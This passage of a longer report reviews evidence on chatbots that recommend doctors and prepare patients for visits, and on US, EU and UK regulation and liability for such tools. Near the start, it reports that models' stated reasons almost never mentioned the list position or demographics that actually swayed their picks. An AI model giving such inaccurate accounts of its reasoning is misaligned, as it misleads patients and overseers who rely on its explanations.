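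A patient may have good reason to ask for a female doctor or one who speaks her language, and a tool should respect that. This differs from a model favoring a group of doctors when the patient hasn't asked it to. Most of the 510 US adults in *Relative Importance of Race, Sex, and Non-demographic Characteristics in Orthopaedic Surgeon Selection* had no preference about a surgeon's sex or race.

The models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. Sex or ethnicity appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons they gave. List position appeared in at most 4%, even though the models were 6.2 percentage points less likely to pick the doctor listed fifth than an identical doctor listed first.

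That matters for paid placement because whoever supplies the list to the chatbot also sets its order. If a directory sells the top places, the buyers could keep some of that advantage in chatbot recommendations that look independent. Payment can also determine who is on the list. Zocdoc charges practices for new patients who book through it, so a tool that searches only Zocdoc leaves out doctors who won't pay. None of these tests measured the effect of payment on a chatbot's recommendations.

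### Three knee surgeons

Suppose a woman with arthritis has decided to have her knee replaced and is choosing among three surgeons, all nearby and covered by her insurance. The figures are invented, and in practice she might have to ask each office for real ones. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far each surgeon's true rate could plausibly be from last year's rate.

| Surgeon | Knee replacements last year | Serious complications | Rate | Plausible range | Wait |
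|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 5 | 2.0% | 0.7% to 4.6% | 16 weeks |
| B | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 6 weeks |
| C | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 13.7% | 2 weeks |

A tool that sorted by complication rate would put C first, although the evidence for C is the weakest of the three. A surgeon whose true complication rate was 5% would have no complications in 25 operations 28% of the time (0.95^25). C may be excellent, but one year without complications in so few patients isn't enough to show it.

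Surgeon A's complication rate looks better than surgeon B's, but B's would also have been 2.0% with one fewer complication. Even if B's true rate were 2%, she would have three or more complications in about one year out of three. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 2% from one of 3%, the patient would need records of about 3,800 operations by each surgeon, which would take 38 years at B's pace.

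The rates could also differ because the surgeons treat different patients. A surgeon who accepts people with diabetes or severe obesity will tend to have more complications than one who turns them away. Surgeons who do more knee replacements have fewer complications on average, so volume counts somewhat against C, but it doesn't help much in choosing between A and B.

The wait is the clearest difference between A and B. If she can manage her pain for four months, A is a reasonable choice. If she stands all day at work and may lose her job, B may suit her better. Before ranking A and B, a useful tool would show her how many operations each rate is based on and ask how long she can wait.

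### Whether better information changes the choice

Published quality data have had little visible effect on where patients go. In 1998, Schneider and Epstein reported on 474 heart bypass patients in Pennsylvania, where the state published death rates for hospitals and surgeons. Only 12% knew about the state's report before their operation, and fewer than 1% both knew the correct rating of their hospital or surgeon and said it had much influence on their choice. A 2018 Cochrane review found low-certainty evidence that publishing performance data makes little or no difference to patients' use of care.

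People do respond to quality information when they are shown it. Gillani and Baig cite an experiment by Yaraghi and colleagues in which patients chose between invented doctors and were considerably more likely to choose those with higher ratings, including clinical ratings. A chatbot could show patients quality data while they are choosing, which a report on a government website doesn't do. But the experiment left out factors such as a long wait or a family doctor's advice. In the Portuguese hospital network, most of the change in patients' care came after they had seen the booking buttons, so ease of booking may influence patients more than a better quality record.

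### Measuring a tool without an answer key

Even when there is no single right choice of doctor, an evaluator can check much of a recommendation. The evaluator can call each doctor's practice to confirm that the doctor treats the patient's problem, works at the listed address, accepts new patients and takes the patient's insurance. The evaluator should then report the share of recommended doctors who pass all four checks. If each fact were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, only about 66% of the doctors would pass.

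The evaluator also needs to find out which suitable doctors the tool leaves out, by comparing its recommendations over many requests with a separate list of all suitable doctors in the area. A tool that sends every patient to the same three surgeons could look perfect on each request while filling those surgeons' waiting lists.

The evaluator can test whether the tool follows a patient's priorities by changing one priority and seeing whether the ranking changes. Gillani and Baig's models did adjust in this way. In those models, the higher rating was worth $366 a visit for a patient new in town but only $47 for an uninsured patient. The ranking should stay the same when the evaluator changes a doctor's name, the order of the directory or whether the doctor has paid for placement. Asking the tool for its reasons can't replace these checks.

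Finally, evaluators need to compare patients who use the tool with patients who use a search engine, an insurer's directory or a referral. The outcomes to measure include how many patients saw a suitable doctor, how long it took, how many calls they made and how many received an unexpected bill.

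## Help in preparing for an appointment

A patient usually has only a few minutes at an appointment to describe her problem, understand the answer and remember what she meant to ask. A chatbot that helps her prepare is less risky than one that tells her whether to go, because a doctor will see her soon and can correct its mistakes. A printed sheet of questions can also help, and researchers have studied such sheets for decades.

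### Question lists on paper

A question prompt list is a sheet that a clinic hands out before a visit, with questions patients often want to ask. The patient marks the ones that matter to her and adds her own. A list for cancer patients might include questions about what treatment they will need, whether it has side effects and how likely the cancer is to return.

On average, these lists have a small effect. *Interventions before consultations to help patients address their information needs* (Kinnersley, Edwards and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 33 randomized trials, with 8,244 patients, of written questions, coaching and other ways of encouraging patients to ask questions. In the 14 trials with usable counts of questions, patients who got this help asked more than the control group, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.36). In the largest of those trials, in Indonesian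 family planning care, they asked 6.3 questions, compared with 4.9 in the control group. Satisfaction rose very slightly, and neither anxiety nor knowledge changed significantly. Visits were not significantly longer overall, though they were slightly longer in the trials of written lists.

A list seems to work better when the doctor takes part. *Promoting patient participation and shortening cancer consultations* (Brown, Butow and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial that randomly gave half of 318 cancer patients a sheet of 17 questions before their first visit with an oncologist. Some of the oncologists went through the sheet with the patient, and the others ran the visit as usual. Patients asked about 11 questions per visit with or without the sheet, but those who had it asked an average of 1.2 or 1.3 questions about their prognosis, compared with 0.8 for those who didn't.

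Giving cancer patients a sheet of questions made visits longer and patients more anxious if the oncologist didn't go through it with them. When the oncologist did, visits were shorter, and patients were less anxious and remembered more. One possible reason is that a patient who reads a question about whether her cancer will return, but isn't invited to ask it, goes home with a new worry.

Later research partly supports this pattern. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer*, pooled 14 trials and found that patients asked more questions when the list came with instructions, such as an explanation for the patient or encouragement from the doctor, but that lists alone had no clear effect. Visits did not get significantly longer. Anxiety rose slightly, but that result depended on two trials, one of them Brown's. In a more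 recent trial in advanced cancer, *Helpfulness of Question Prompt Sheet for Patient-Physician Communication*, the sheet did not increase anxiety. Patients rated it about as helpful as a general information sheet, though they preferred the prompt sheet after trying both.

*Optimizing the design and implementation of question prompt lists* reports that 26 of 57 studies described patients as more confident about raising questions, while seven described confusion or anxiety caused by the lists' topics or wording. A shorter list may avoid some of these problems. In *Can consumers learn to ask three questions to improve shared decision making*, patients watched a brief video in the waiting room that taught them three general questions, and most then asked at least one.

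A printed list of questions for an appointment has to suit everyone who receives it, and many lists are written for patients who already have a diagnosis. A chatbot can instead ask a patient why she is going to the appointment and suggest questions for her situation.

### The Google trial

Google researchers tested such a chatbot in a randomized trial. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash instructions to lead patients through five steps:

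1. Gather context, such as the type of visit, the symptoms and the relevant medical history.
2. Explain what is likely to happen, including questions the doctor may ask and tests the doctor may order.
3. Answer general health questions in plain language.
4. Suggest questions and topics to raise, including alternatives and what to do if a treatment fails.
5. Write a summary for the patient to use at the visit, and update it after every message.

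Patients first chose what they wanted help with, and the chatbot prioritized the steps that served those goals. The researchers tested a standard version and one with shorter replies, and combined the results in the main analysis because they were similar.

The control chatbot used the same model and screens. Its instructions were to respond as it normally would, stay on health topics and not give medical advice, diagnoses or treatment recommendations. It also had to keep a summary, with suggested headings such as "Questions to Ask Your Doctor." Its instructions therefore covered some of what a prepared patient needs but included no plan for the conversation. The trial measured the value of the intervention chatbot's plan. It had no group that prepared with a printed list or without help.

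The participants were US adults who used the Google Health app on Android phones. Right after the conversation, they rated their preparation on five-point scales. Three primary care clinicians, who did not know the study's design, also rated a sample of 272 completed conversations, one clinician per conversation. The table shows the share of ratings that were 4 or 5. For the clinicians, a conversation counted only if every relevant step got a 4 or 5.

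| Rating | Structured chatbot | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Patient felt confident about making the most of the visit | 81.4% | 69.6% |
| Patient was satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Patient was likely to use it again | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| Clinician found it comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
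| Clinician found it suited to the patient | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Clinician found it safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Clinician found it appropriate | 93.7% | 91.6% |

The differences in safety and appropriateness could easily be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. The structured chatbot had a built-in advantage on comprehensiveness, because the clinicians rated the same five steps it was instructed to follow. The two chatbots were almost equally comprehensive (89.0% and 88.5%) on the suggested questions and topics, the step that most resembles a prompt list. The structured chatbot's suggestions suited the patient more often (98.9% and 92.3%), which may be why its users felt surer of what to ask.

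### Who took part and what happened at the visit

The researchers randomized 5,960 people but analyzed only 802. Most of the others, 4,304 people, never started a conversation. Their loss is less damaging than it looks because they can't have left in response to anything the chatbot did. However, the results describe only people motivated enough to begin.

The exclusions after that point are more troubling. Half of those who started with the structured chatbot stayed in the analysis, compared with 42% of those who started with the control. The researchers removed conversations that were empty, were unrelated to health or began outside the intended part of the app, along with a few from ineligible people. If one chatbot's opening message made people more likely to give up, the comparison would have left out some of its failures.

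The remaining groups also differed in visit type, with specialist visits making up 35.2% of conversations with the structured chatbot and 22.7% of those with the control. After adjustment for this and other differences, users of the structured chatbot were still more likely to feel prepared, know what to ask and be satisfied. Their advantages in making the most of the visit and wanting to use the tool again were no longer statistically significant. Only 460 of the 866 conversations led to a completed survey.

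The ban on medical advice may have made the control less useful than the chatbots people use at home. The ban is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the groups, because the standard version of the structured chatbot had it too, although that version, unlike the control, was explicitly allowed to answer general medical questions.

The evidence is weakest on what happened at the appointment. Follow-up surveys two weeks later covered 95 conversations, and the patient had seen a clinician in only 59 of those cases. Of these patients, 33 of 46 in the structured group (72%) and nine of 13 in the control group (69%) said they had raised the topics they had prepared. If one more patient in the control group had said so, that group would have had the higher rate. No one recorded the visits or asked the patients' doctors about them. Many trials of paper lists did record visits and count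 the questions, so paper lists have better evidence on this point.

All the researchers worked for Google, and its parent company paid for the study. They published the chatbots' instructions, so others can check them and try to repeat the result.

### Why patients and clinicians gave different ratings

Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, and concluded that a patient's satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. That is probably right, but their test was too weak to show that the two are unrelated. They tested for correlations stronger than 0.30, so they could have missed weaker ones. Most clinician ratings were also high, which left little variation to compare, and a single clinician's rating is an imprecise measure of a conversation's quality.

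Patients' and clinicians' judgments of the chatbot's help are probably only weakly linked. A patient knows whether she feels calmer and whether her main worry is on the list, but she may not notice that the chatbot never asked about her medicines. A clinician can spot that omission but can't tell whether the patient will have the confidence to speak up.

The two groups also differed in Brodeur and colleagues' Boston study of Google's AMIE chatbot, where physicians rated AMIE's empathy and its understanding of patients' concerns more highly than the patients did. A developer who relies on only one group's ratings could miss problems that the other group would notice.

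### Chatbots that interview the patient for the doctor

Some tools also prepare the doctor. The chatbot interviews the patient before the visit and sends the doctor a summary.

The largest trial of this approach tested PreA, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, at two busy hospitals in western China. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,069 patients who were about to see one of 111 specialists. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA on their own, use it with help from staff or not use it. PreA interviewed patients by voice or text for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation.

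Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). Doctors needed about 11 seconds longer to read PreA's report than the control group's report, so their net saving was roughly 65 seconds per patient. Patients spent about two minutes longer in total, because the interview took more time than the shorter consultation saved. Help from staff made no significant difference.

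Patients who used PreA alone rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 without PreA, and found their doctors more attentive despite the shorter visits. These ratings may be somewhat inflated, since patients knew whether they had used the chatbot. Doctors rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it. That comparison means little because the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

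A referral letter or a questionnaire would have been a fairer comparison for PreA. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes a form, without AI, that patients filled in before seeing their family doctor. Some patients said it made better use of the visit because the conversation had already begun. Part of PreA's benefit may come simply from giving the doctor an account of the problem in advance.

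Doctors in the PreA trial also saw more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it (28.5 compared with 24.8). This comparison was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The time savings may not carry over to countries with longer visits. The trial also did not measure whether patients got the right diagnosis or recovered sooner.

The AMIE study had no comparison group, but it shows how clinicians used AMIE's summaries in a busy clinic. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the summary or transcript before the visit. In the other 44, they found the material helpful 75% of the time and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did 57% of the time. In interviews, they described spending less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do. Some found it inefficient to read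 the material outside their usual preparation time, because they then had to review the same patient twice.

A physician watched every AMIE conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though supervisors added a clarification or correction in three cases. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would recognize an emergency.

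### A wrong diagnosis or too many questions

A patient who gets possible diagnoses before a visit may fixate on the wrong one. AMIE's first suggestion was right in 55 of 98 cases (56%), so a patient who remembered only that suggestion would have arrived with the wrong idea in the other 43. AMIE's supervisors also warned that the chatbot could reinforce health anxiety and that a suggested diagnosis could keep people from considering others.

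To check whether PreA had influenced the specialists, Tao and colleagues compared their clinical notes on PreA patients with those on other patients. A computer program could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and the numbers of diagnoses and tests did not differ significantly. These results make a large overall effect less likely, but they can't show how often a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion. A tool that only helps patients prepare can avoid much of this risk by suggesting questions without naming a likely disease.

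Good preparation can also leave patients with more questions than the visit has time for. Middleton, McKinley and Gillies (2006) tested a form on which patients listed what they wanted to discuss with their family doctor. Doctors identified 0.2 more problems per visit, and visits lasted 0.9 minutes longer. The time spent on each problem did not change.

US primary care visits typically last 15 to 20 minutes, and British ones often last 10 or less. If a ten-minute visit leaves four minutes for questions, a patient with 12 questions has 20 seconds for each. Google's standard chatbot had instructions to identify the three most important questions, but also to bring up other conditions, alternatives, next steps and what might go wrong later, any of which could make the list longer.

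Suppose a 60-year-old man with heartburn asks a chatbot to help him prepare for a ten-minute visit. A poor list might look like this:

1. Do I have a hiatal hernia?
2. What are all the possible causes of heartburn?
3. Should I have an endoscopy, a breath test and allergy tests?
4. Which foods should I avoid?
5. Is it safe to take acid-reducing drugs for years?
6. Would probiotics help?
7. Could it be stress?
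8. Can you look at my knee as well?

A better list would start with what the doctor needs to know:

- **Tell the doctor first:** For two weeks, food has been sticking on the way down, and I have lost weight without trying. I take ibuprofen for my knee most days.
- **Ask:** What could be making food stick, and what test do I need?
- **Ask:** Could the ibuprofen be making this worse, and what could I take instead?
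- **Ask:** Which changes should make me call you right away?

The first list starts with a diagnosis he has read about and never mentions his trouble swallowing, which can be a sign of esophageal cancer. The second tells the doctor about the swallowing immediately and leaves out questions that can wait. To write the second list, the chatbot would have had to ask about swallowing, since he might not connect it with his heartburn. The chatbot should also tell him to call the doctor's office now and ask to be seen sooner.

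### A summary that leaves out a warning sign

A summary can omit a symptom because the chatbot never asked about it, or because the patient mentioned it and the chatbot left it out. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, point out that these failures need different corrections. To prevent the first, the chatbot could ask about other concerns before going into detail on one. The wording of that question may matter. They cite a study of 20 family doctors in which fewer concerns went unaddressed when doctors asked about "something else," and visits did not get longer.

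A summary can also keep a symptom but change its meaning. If a patient says she thinks her symptoms are anxiety, the summary could state that anxiety caused them. If the woman with the tight chest said that climbing the stairs had left her breathless, a summary might record the climb as the cause, and a doctor reading quickly might not ask about the breathlessness.

How often this happens in pre-visit interviews is unknown. Sorin and Klang cite a study in which GPT-4 left clinically relevant information out of 47% of its summaries of emergency department notes, but that was an older model summarizing notes written by clinicians. In the Google trial, clinicians rated 93.7% of the structured chatbot's summaries as comprehensive, but they knew only what was in the conversation, so they couldn't tell what the patient had never mentioned.

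Patients can check a summary before it goes to the doctor, and they may well correct a wrong date. But they are less likely to notice that a symptom is missing if they don't know it matters. Many participants in Bean's experiment left symptoms out of their first message for the same reason.

Even a complete summary may arrive too late. Patients could talk to AMIE up to five days before their visit, and clinicians often had no chance to read the result. Sorin and Klang propose that a clinic's chatbot alert staff as soon as a patient mentions a potentially urgent symptom. They give the example of a patient who comes in about a rash and then mentions that she became breathless that morning. A chatbot on a patient's own phone may have no staff to alert, so it has to tell her to seek care immediately instead of listing the symptom for her appointment.

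## Regulation and liability

Software that gives medical information to patients can be a medical device under US law even when software that gives the same information to doctors is not. Software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support for clinicians but created no equivalent exemption for software that gives patients medical recommendations.

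### The exemption for clinicians' software

The FDA published its current reading of the exemption on January 29, 2026. The guidance is not legally binding, but companies rely on it to predict what the agency will do. A program escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
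3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The first criterion rules out the software that reads mammograms and colonoscopy video. It also distinguishes single results from streams of data. One blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. A program may use a doctor's written report of an abnormal heart rhythm, but not the ECG trace itself.

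Under the third criterion, the software may offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but may not issue a specific diagnosis or directive. The FDA makes an allowance when only one option is clinically appropriate. If only one antibiotic is appropriate, for example, a program that recommends it for a doctor to consider is still a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against the program.

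To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker describe the intended users and patients, the data the program needs, and how the maker developed and tested the algorithm. The program should also point out missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its output. The FDA therefore considers a program a device if it detects sepsis or stroke and sounds an alarm.

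This criterion concerns only what the software lets a clinician do, so a program can qualify for the exemption without anyone having shown that its users catch its mistakes. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians missed many errors even when they had time to look for them.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers can't meet the third criterion, and the FDA states that such software meets the definition of a device. One of the agency's examples is an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from her meal, blood glucose and planned exercise.

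### Devices the FDA leaves alone

Many patient tools that count as devices never go through FDA review. Under a policy called enforcement discretion, the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules for software it considers lower risk. The FDA's list of examples includes software that:

- uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional;
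- uses a questionnaire about symptoms to recommend the most suitable type of health care facility;
- tells patients about interactions between the drugs they take.

The first two examples describe a traditional symptom checker. The third would cover an app that warned the man with COVID-19 about his simvastatin. The FDA does not treat the insulin app the same way, because its general policy covers only software that helps patients manage a condition without suggesting a specific treatment.

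It is unclear how far these examples cover a chatbot, which may move from listing causes to recommending a drug. The only dated entry on the list is from 2016, years before chatbots of this kind. The list is not exhaustive, so the FDA could treat chatbots the same way, but developers can't be sure it will.

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) is a separate policy for products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. Under it, the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products whose claims concern things like sleep, fitness or stress. These products may mention a chronic disease only to explain how healthy habits can reduce its risk or help people live with it. A sleep app can suggest that a user see a professional about an unusual reading, but it can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A chatbot that tells someone her chest tightness may be a heart attack is well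 outside this policy.

### One function for two users

The table applies the FDA's criteria and examples to four versions of a hypothetical commercial program that works out what may be causing a patient's symptoms and what to do next.

| What the program does | Offered to a doctor | Offered to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Lists possible causes of heartburn, with its sources | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if it uses a checklist of common symptoms |
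| Names a single cause of heartburn | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if no other cause is likely | Device, with no listed exception that clearly applies |
| Uses an ECG report and troponin results to warn of a possible heart attack | Device under active oversight | Device, with no listed exception that clearly applies |
| Uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend where to treat new chest pain | Probably a device under active oversight, because the decision is urgent | Device, but similar to one of the listed exceptions |

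In the last row, the doctor's version may face stricter regulation than the patient's, although the doctor is better able to recognize a bad recommendation. The difference comes from two policies written for different purposes. Urgency disqualifies a clinician's tool from the exemption, while the list of patient tools contains no explicit exception for emergencies. The FDA could still decide that a program for chest pain is not low risk.

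### Intended use and general-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot can answer all four of these questions, but whether it is legally a medical device depends first on what its maker intends it for. A chatbot advertised for diagnosing chest pain is a device, but a company that offers one for writing, coding and general questions has a good argument that it is not, even if millions of people ask it about their health.

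Under the FDA's regulations, evidence of a product's intended use can come from its design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it, so the company's own description is not always decisive. This makes health versions of chatbots harder to classify. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, but invites users to upload medical records and ask about them. This design is stronger evidence of a medical purpose than the design of an ordinary chatbot.

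The FDA has shown little interest in testing this boundary. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, put ChatGPT in the same category as Google and told Fox News that "we're not going to outrun that lion," according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). He said the agency would not shut down such a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, wants regulators to judge a chatbot by what it does, not by how its maker markets it, and does not think a disclaimer should be enough to avoid review.

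They disagree about where to draw the line between information and advice. Search engines also return pages with wrong medical information, and few people want the FDA to review search results. But a chatbot can apply the information to a particular patient and tell her what to do, which makes it much closer to the insulin app than to a search engine.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. The FDA's paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no policy, according to its web page. The page also leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to adopt the paper's ideas.

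The paper sorts software functions on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, and the other how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on the first axis:

- information that does not direct an action, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease;
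- information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
- action that a health professional supervises;
- fully autonomous action.

Risk depends on what the software does as well as how independently it acts. Software that prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same supervision. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper also classifies suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department as high risk, although the software only provides information. By that standard, the chatbot used by the woman with the tight chest would be high risk.

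Several of the FDA's ideas would particularly affect tools for patients. The agency is considering a higher risk rating for these tools because patients may not recognize a wrong output, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A directive answer would still count as directive if it included "talk to your doctor." The FDA would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since a chatbot may begin with general facts and end by telling the patient what to do. It would count needless referrals as harmful because they can cause anxiety, waste resources and make people trust the tool less, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

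The paper bases its approach to evaluation before sale on how doctors qualify. No exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet, so medical schools and licensing boards test a range of skills and then supervise practice. The FDA suggests a similar competency assessment in two phases.

In the first phase, the maker would run many test cases on the finished product, not just on the underlying LLM. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, covering safety, clinical skill, consistency across situations and patients, and ability to carry out tasks. Among other things, the tests would check whether the software recognizes emergencies, avoids being too reassuring, asks the right follow-up questions and communicates at the patient's level of health literacy. In the second phase, the maker would confirm the results under more realistic conditions, using old patient records, actors playing patients or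 a prospective trial. The amount of evidence needed would depend on the product's position on the grid, and many products would not need a trial.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitored the product more closely afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies win FDA clearance and says it has proposed this trade since 2024, argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. A device regulation specialist replies in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice and may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring. The trade is riskier for patients' tools because a chatbot's maker usually sees only the conversation, while a hospital can compare a recommendation with what later happened to the patient.

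The FDA's discussion paper does not settle whether a given function is a device, which is the most important question for chatbot makers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out this gap and adds that it is unclear how the grid relates to the FDA's three existing device classes. Formal policy could take months or years.

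There is little precedent for regulating medical devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees, citing an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its LLM conducts the conversation, but a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision determines the medical content. The two sources may disagree only about whether this counts as regulated generative AI.

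### Disagreements in the comments

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. The sharpest disagreement affecting patients was over whether the tools they use deserve extra scrutiny.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a tool should not count as riskier just because its user is a patient. The Chamber, a business federation, wants the FDA to consider what happens between the tool's output and any medical action. A tool that prepares a patient for an appointment is less risky than one that tells her to change her medication immediately, because a clinician will review the first tool's output.

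That distinction is sound, but it supports stricter rules for many patients' tools. If risk depends on whether a qualified person checks the advice, then advice a patient follows alone at home will usually be riskier than the same advice given to a doctor. The Chamber's argument is strongest for tools such as the question lists and pre-visit interviews described earlier.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it could suggest that software has general, humanlike ability. It would rather have makers prove performance on specific tasks. It asks for clear criteria and worked examples for placing a product on the grid, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products that fall just on the easier side. The request for examples is more important than the objection to the word, since the FDA's proposed tests already cover specific skills.

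Doctors' organizations put more weight on oversight and responsibility. In a statement on generative AI, the AMA called for risk-based regulation that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. At its annual meeting, it adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions on its own. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing health care providers also want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

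### The rules in Europe and the United Kingdom

Unlike US law, the European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software with a medical purpose as a device whether a doctor or a patient uses it. It has no general exemption for software whose reasoning clinicians can check.

In the EU, the class of medical software depends mainly on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess the maker's evidence for all three classes. A program that lists causes of heartburn for a doctor would therefore need outside review in the EU, though it might need none in the United States.

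General-purpose chatbots can avoid these rules in Europe too, because the regulation defines a device's intended purpose largely by what the maker writes in its labels, instructions and advertising. Some other obligations still apply. Since August 2026, for example, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The Act will also impose stricter duties on AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Those duties were due to take effect in August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed postponing them by a year.

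In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also cover software for both patients and clinicians. They still follow older European rules, which put much decision support software in class I. Manufacturers generally certify class I products themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to move more software into higher classes, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in health care. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

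### Prescriptions in Utah

In all these rules, a person is supposed to make the final decision. Two pilots in Utah go further by letting software issue prescriptions.

Utah had already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions when a second pilot began on October 5, 2026. In this pilot, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, then checks only a weekly sample for later patients. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

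For the first 100 patients, the software is clinical decision support, because a physician decides whether to follow its recommendation. From the 101st patient on, it is neither clinician nor patient decision support. The patient can decline the cream, but no professional has decided that she should have it. On the FDA's grid, the software would move from supervised toward autonomous action, while the consequences of an error would stay fairly limited.

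The short list of drugs is therefore as important to the pilot's safety as the doctor's reviews. A review after the fact can improve later prescriptions but can't prevent the first harm, and a weekly sample may miss a rare mistake, so the same schedule would be much harder to defend for insulin.

In an opinion article responding to autonomous prescribing in Utah, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, wrote that physicians must be able to trust that such systems have been rigorously evaluated before they enter patient care (quoted in Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The Utah pilots may provide some of the evidence for that evaluation. Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but it can't exempt a company from federal device law.

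### Who answers for harm

A doctor who uses a decision support tool still has the same professional duties. If she follows a wrong recommendation and the patient is hurt, a US court will generally ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same. The software's advice may help explain her decision, but it does not automatically excuse it. She could also face a claim for ignoring a correct recommendation. The hospital may share responsibility if it chose the tool carelessly or failed to train its staff to use it.

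Providers reasonably object to this arrangement. A doctor can judge whether advice fits her patient, but the maker and the hospital can better measure how often a tool such as the Epic Sepsis Model fails. Holding developers responsible for a tool's overall performance, and clinicians for using it sensibly, would match responsibility to what each can check.

A chatbot has no medical license that could be revoked, and its maker normally has no doctor-patient relationship with the user. An injured patient therefore has to rely on claims other than malpractice, such as that the product was defective, that the company was negligent or failed to warn her, or that it misled consumers about safety.

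American courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's answer is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher, holding that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are like the ideas in that book. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge allowed product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the design of a chatbot app. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

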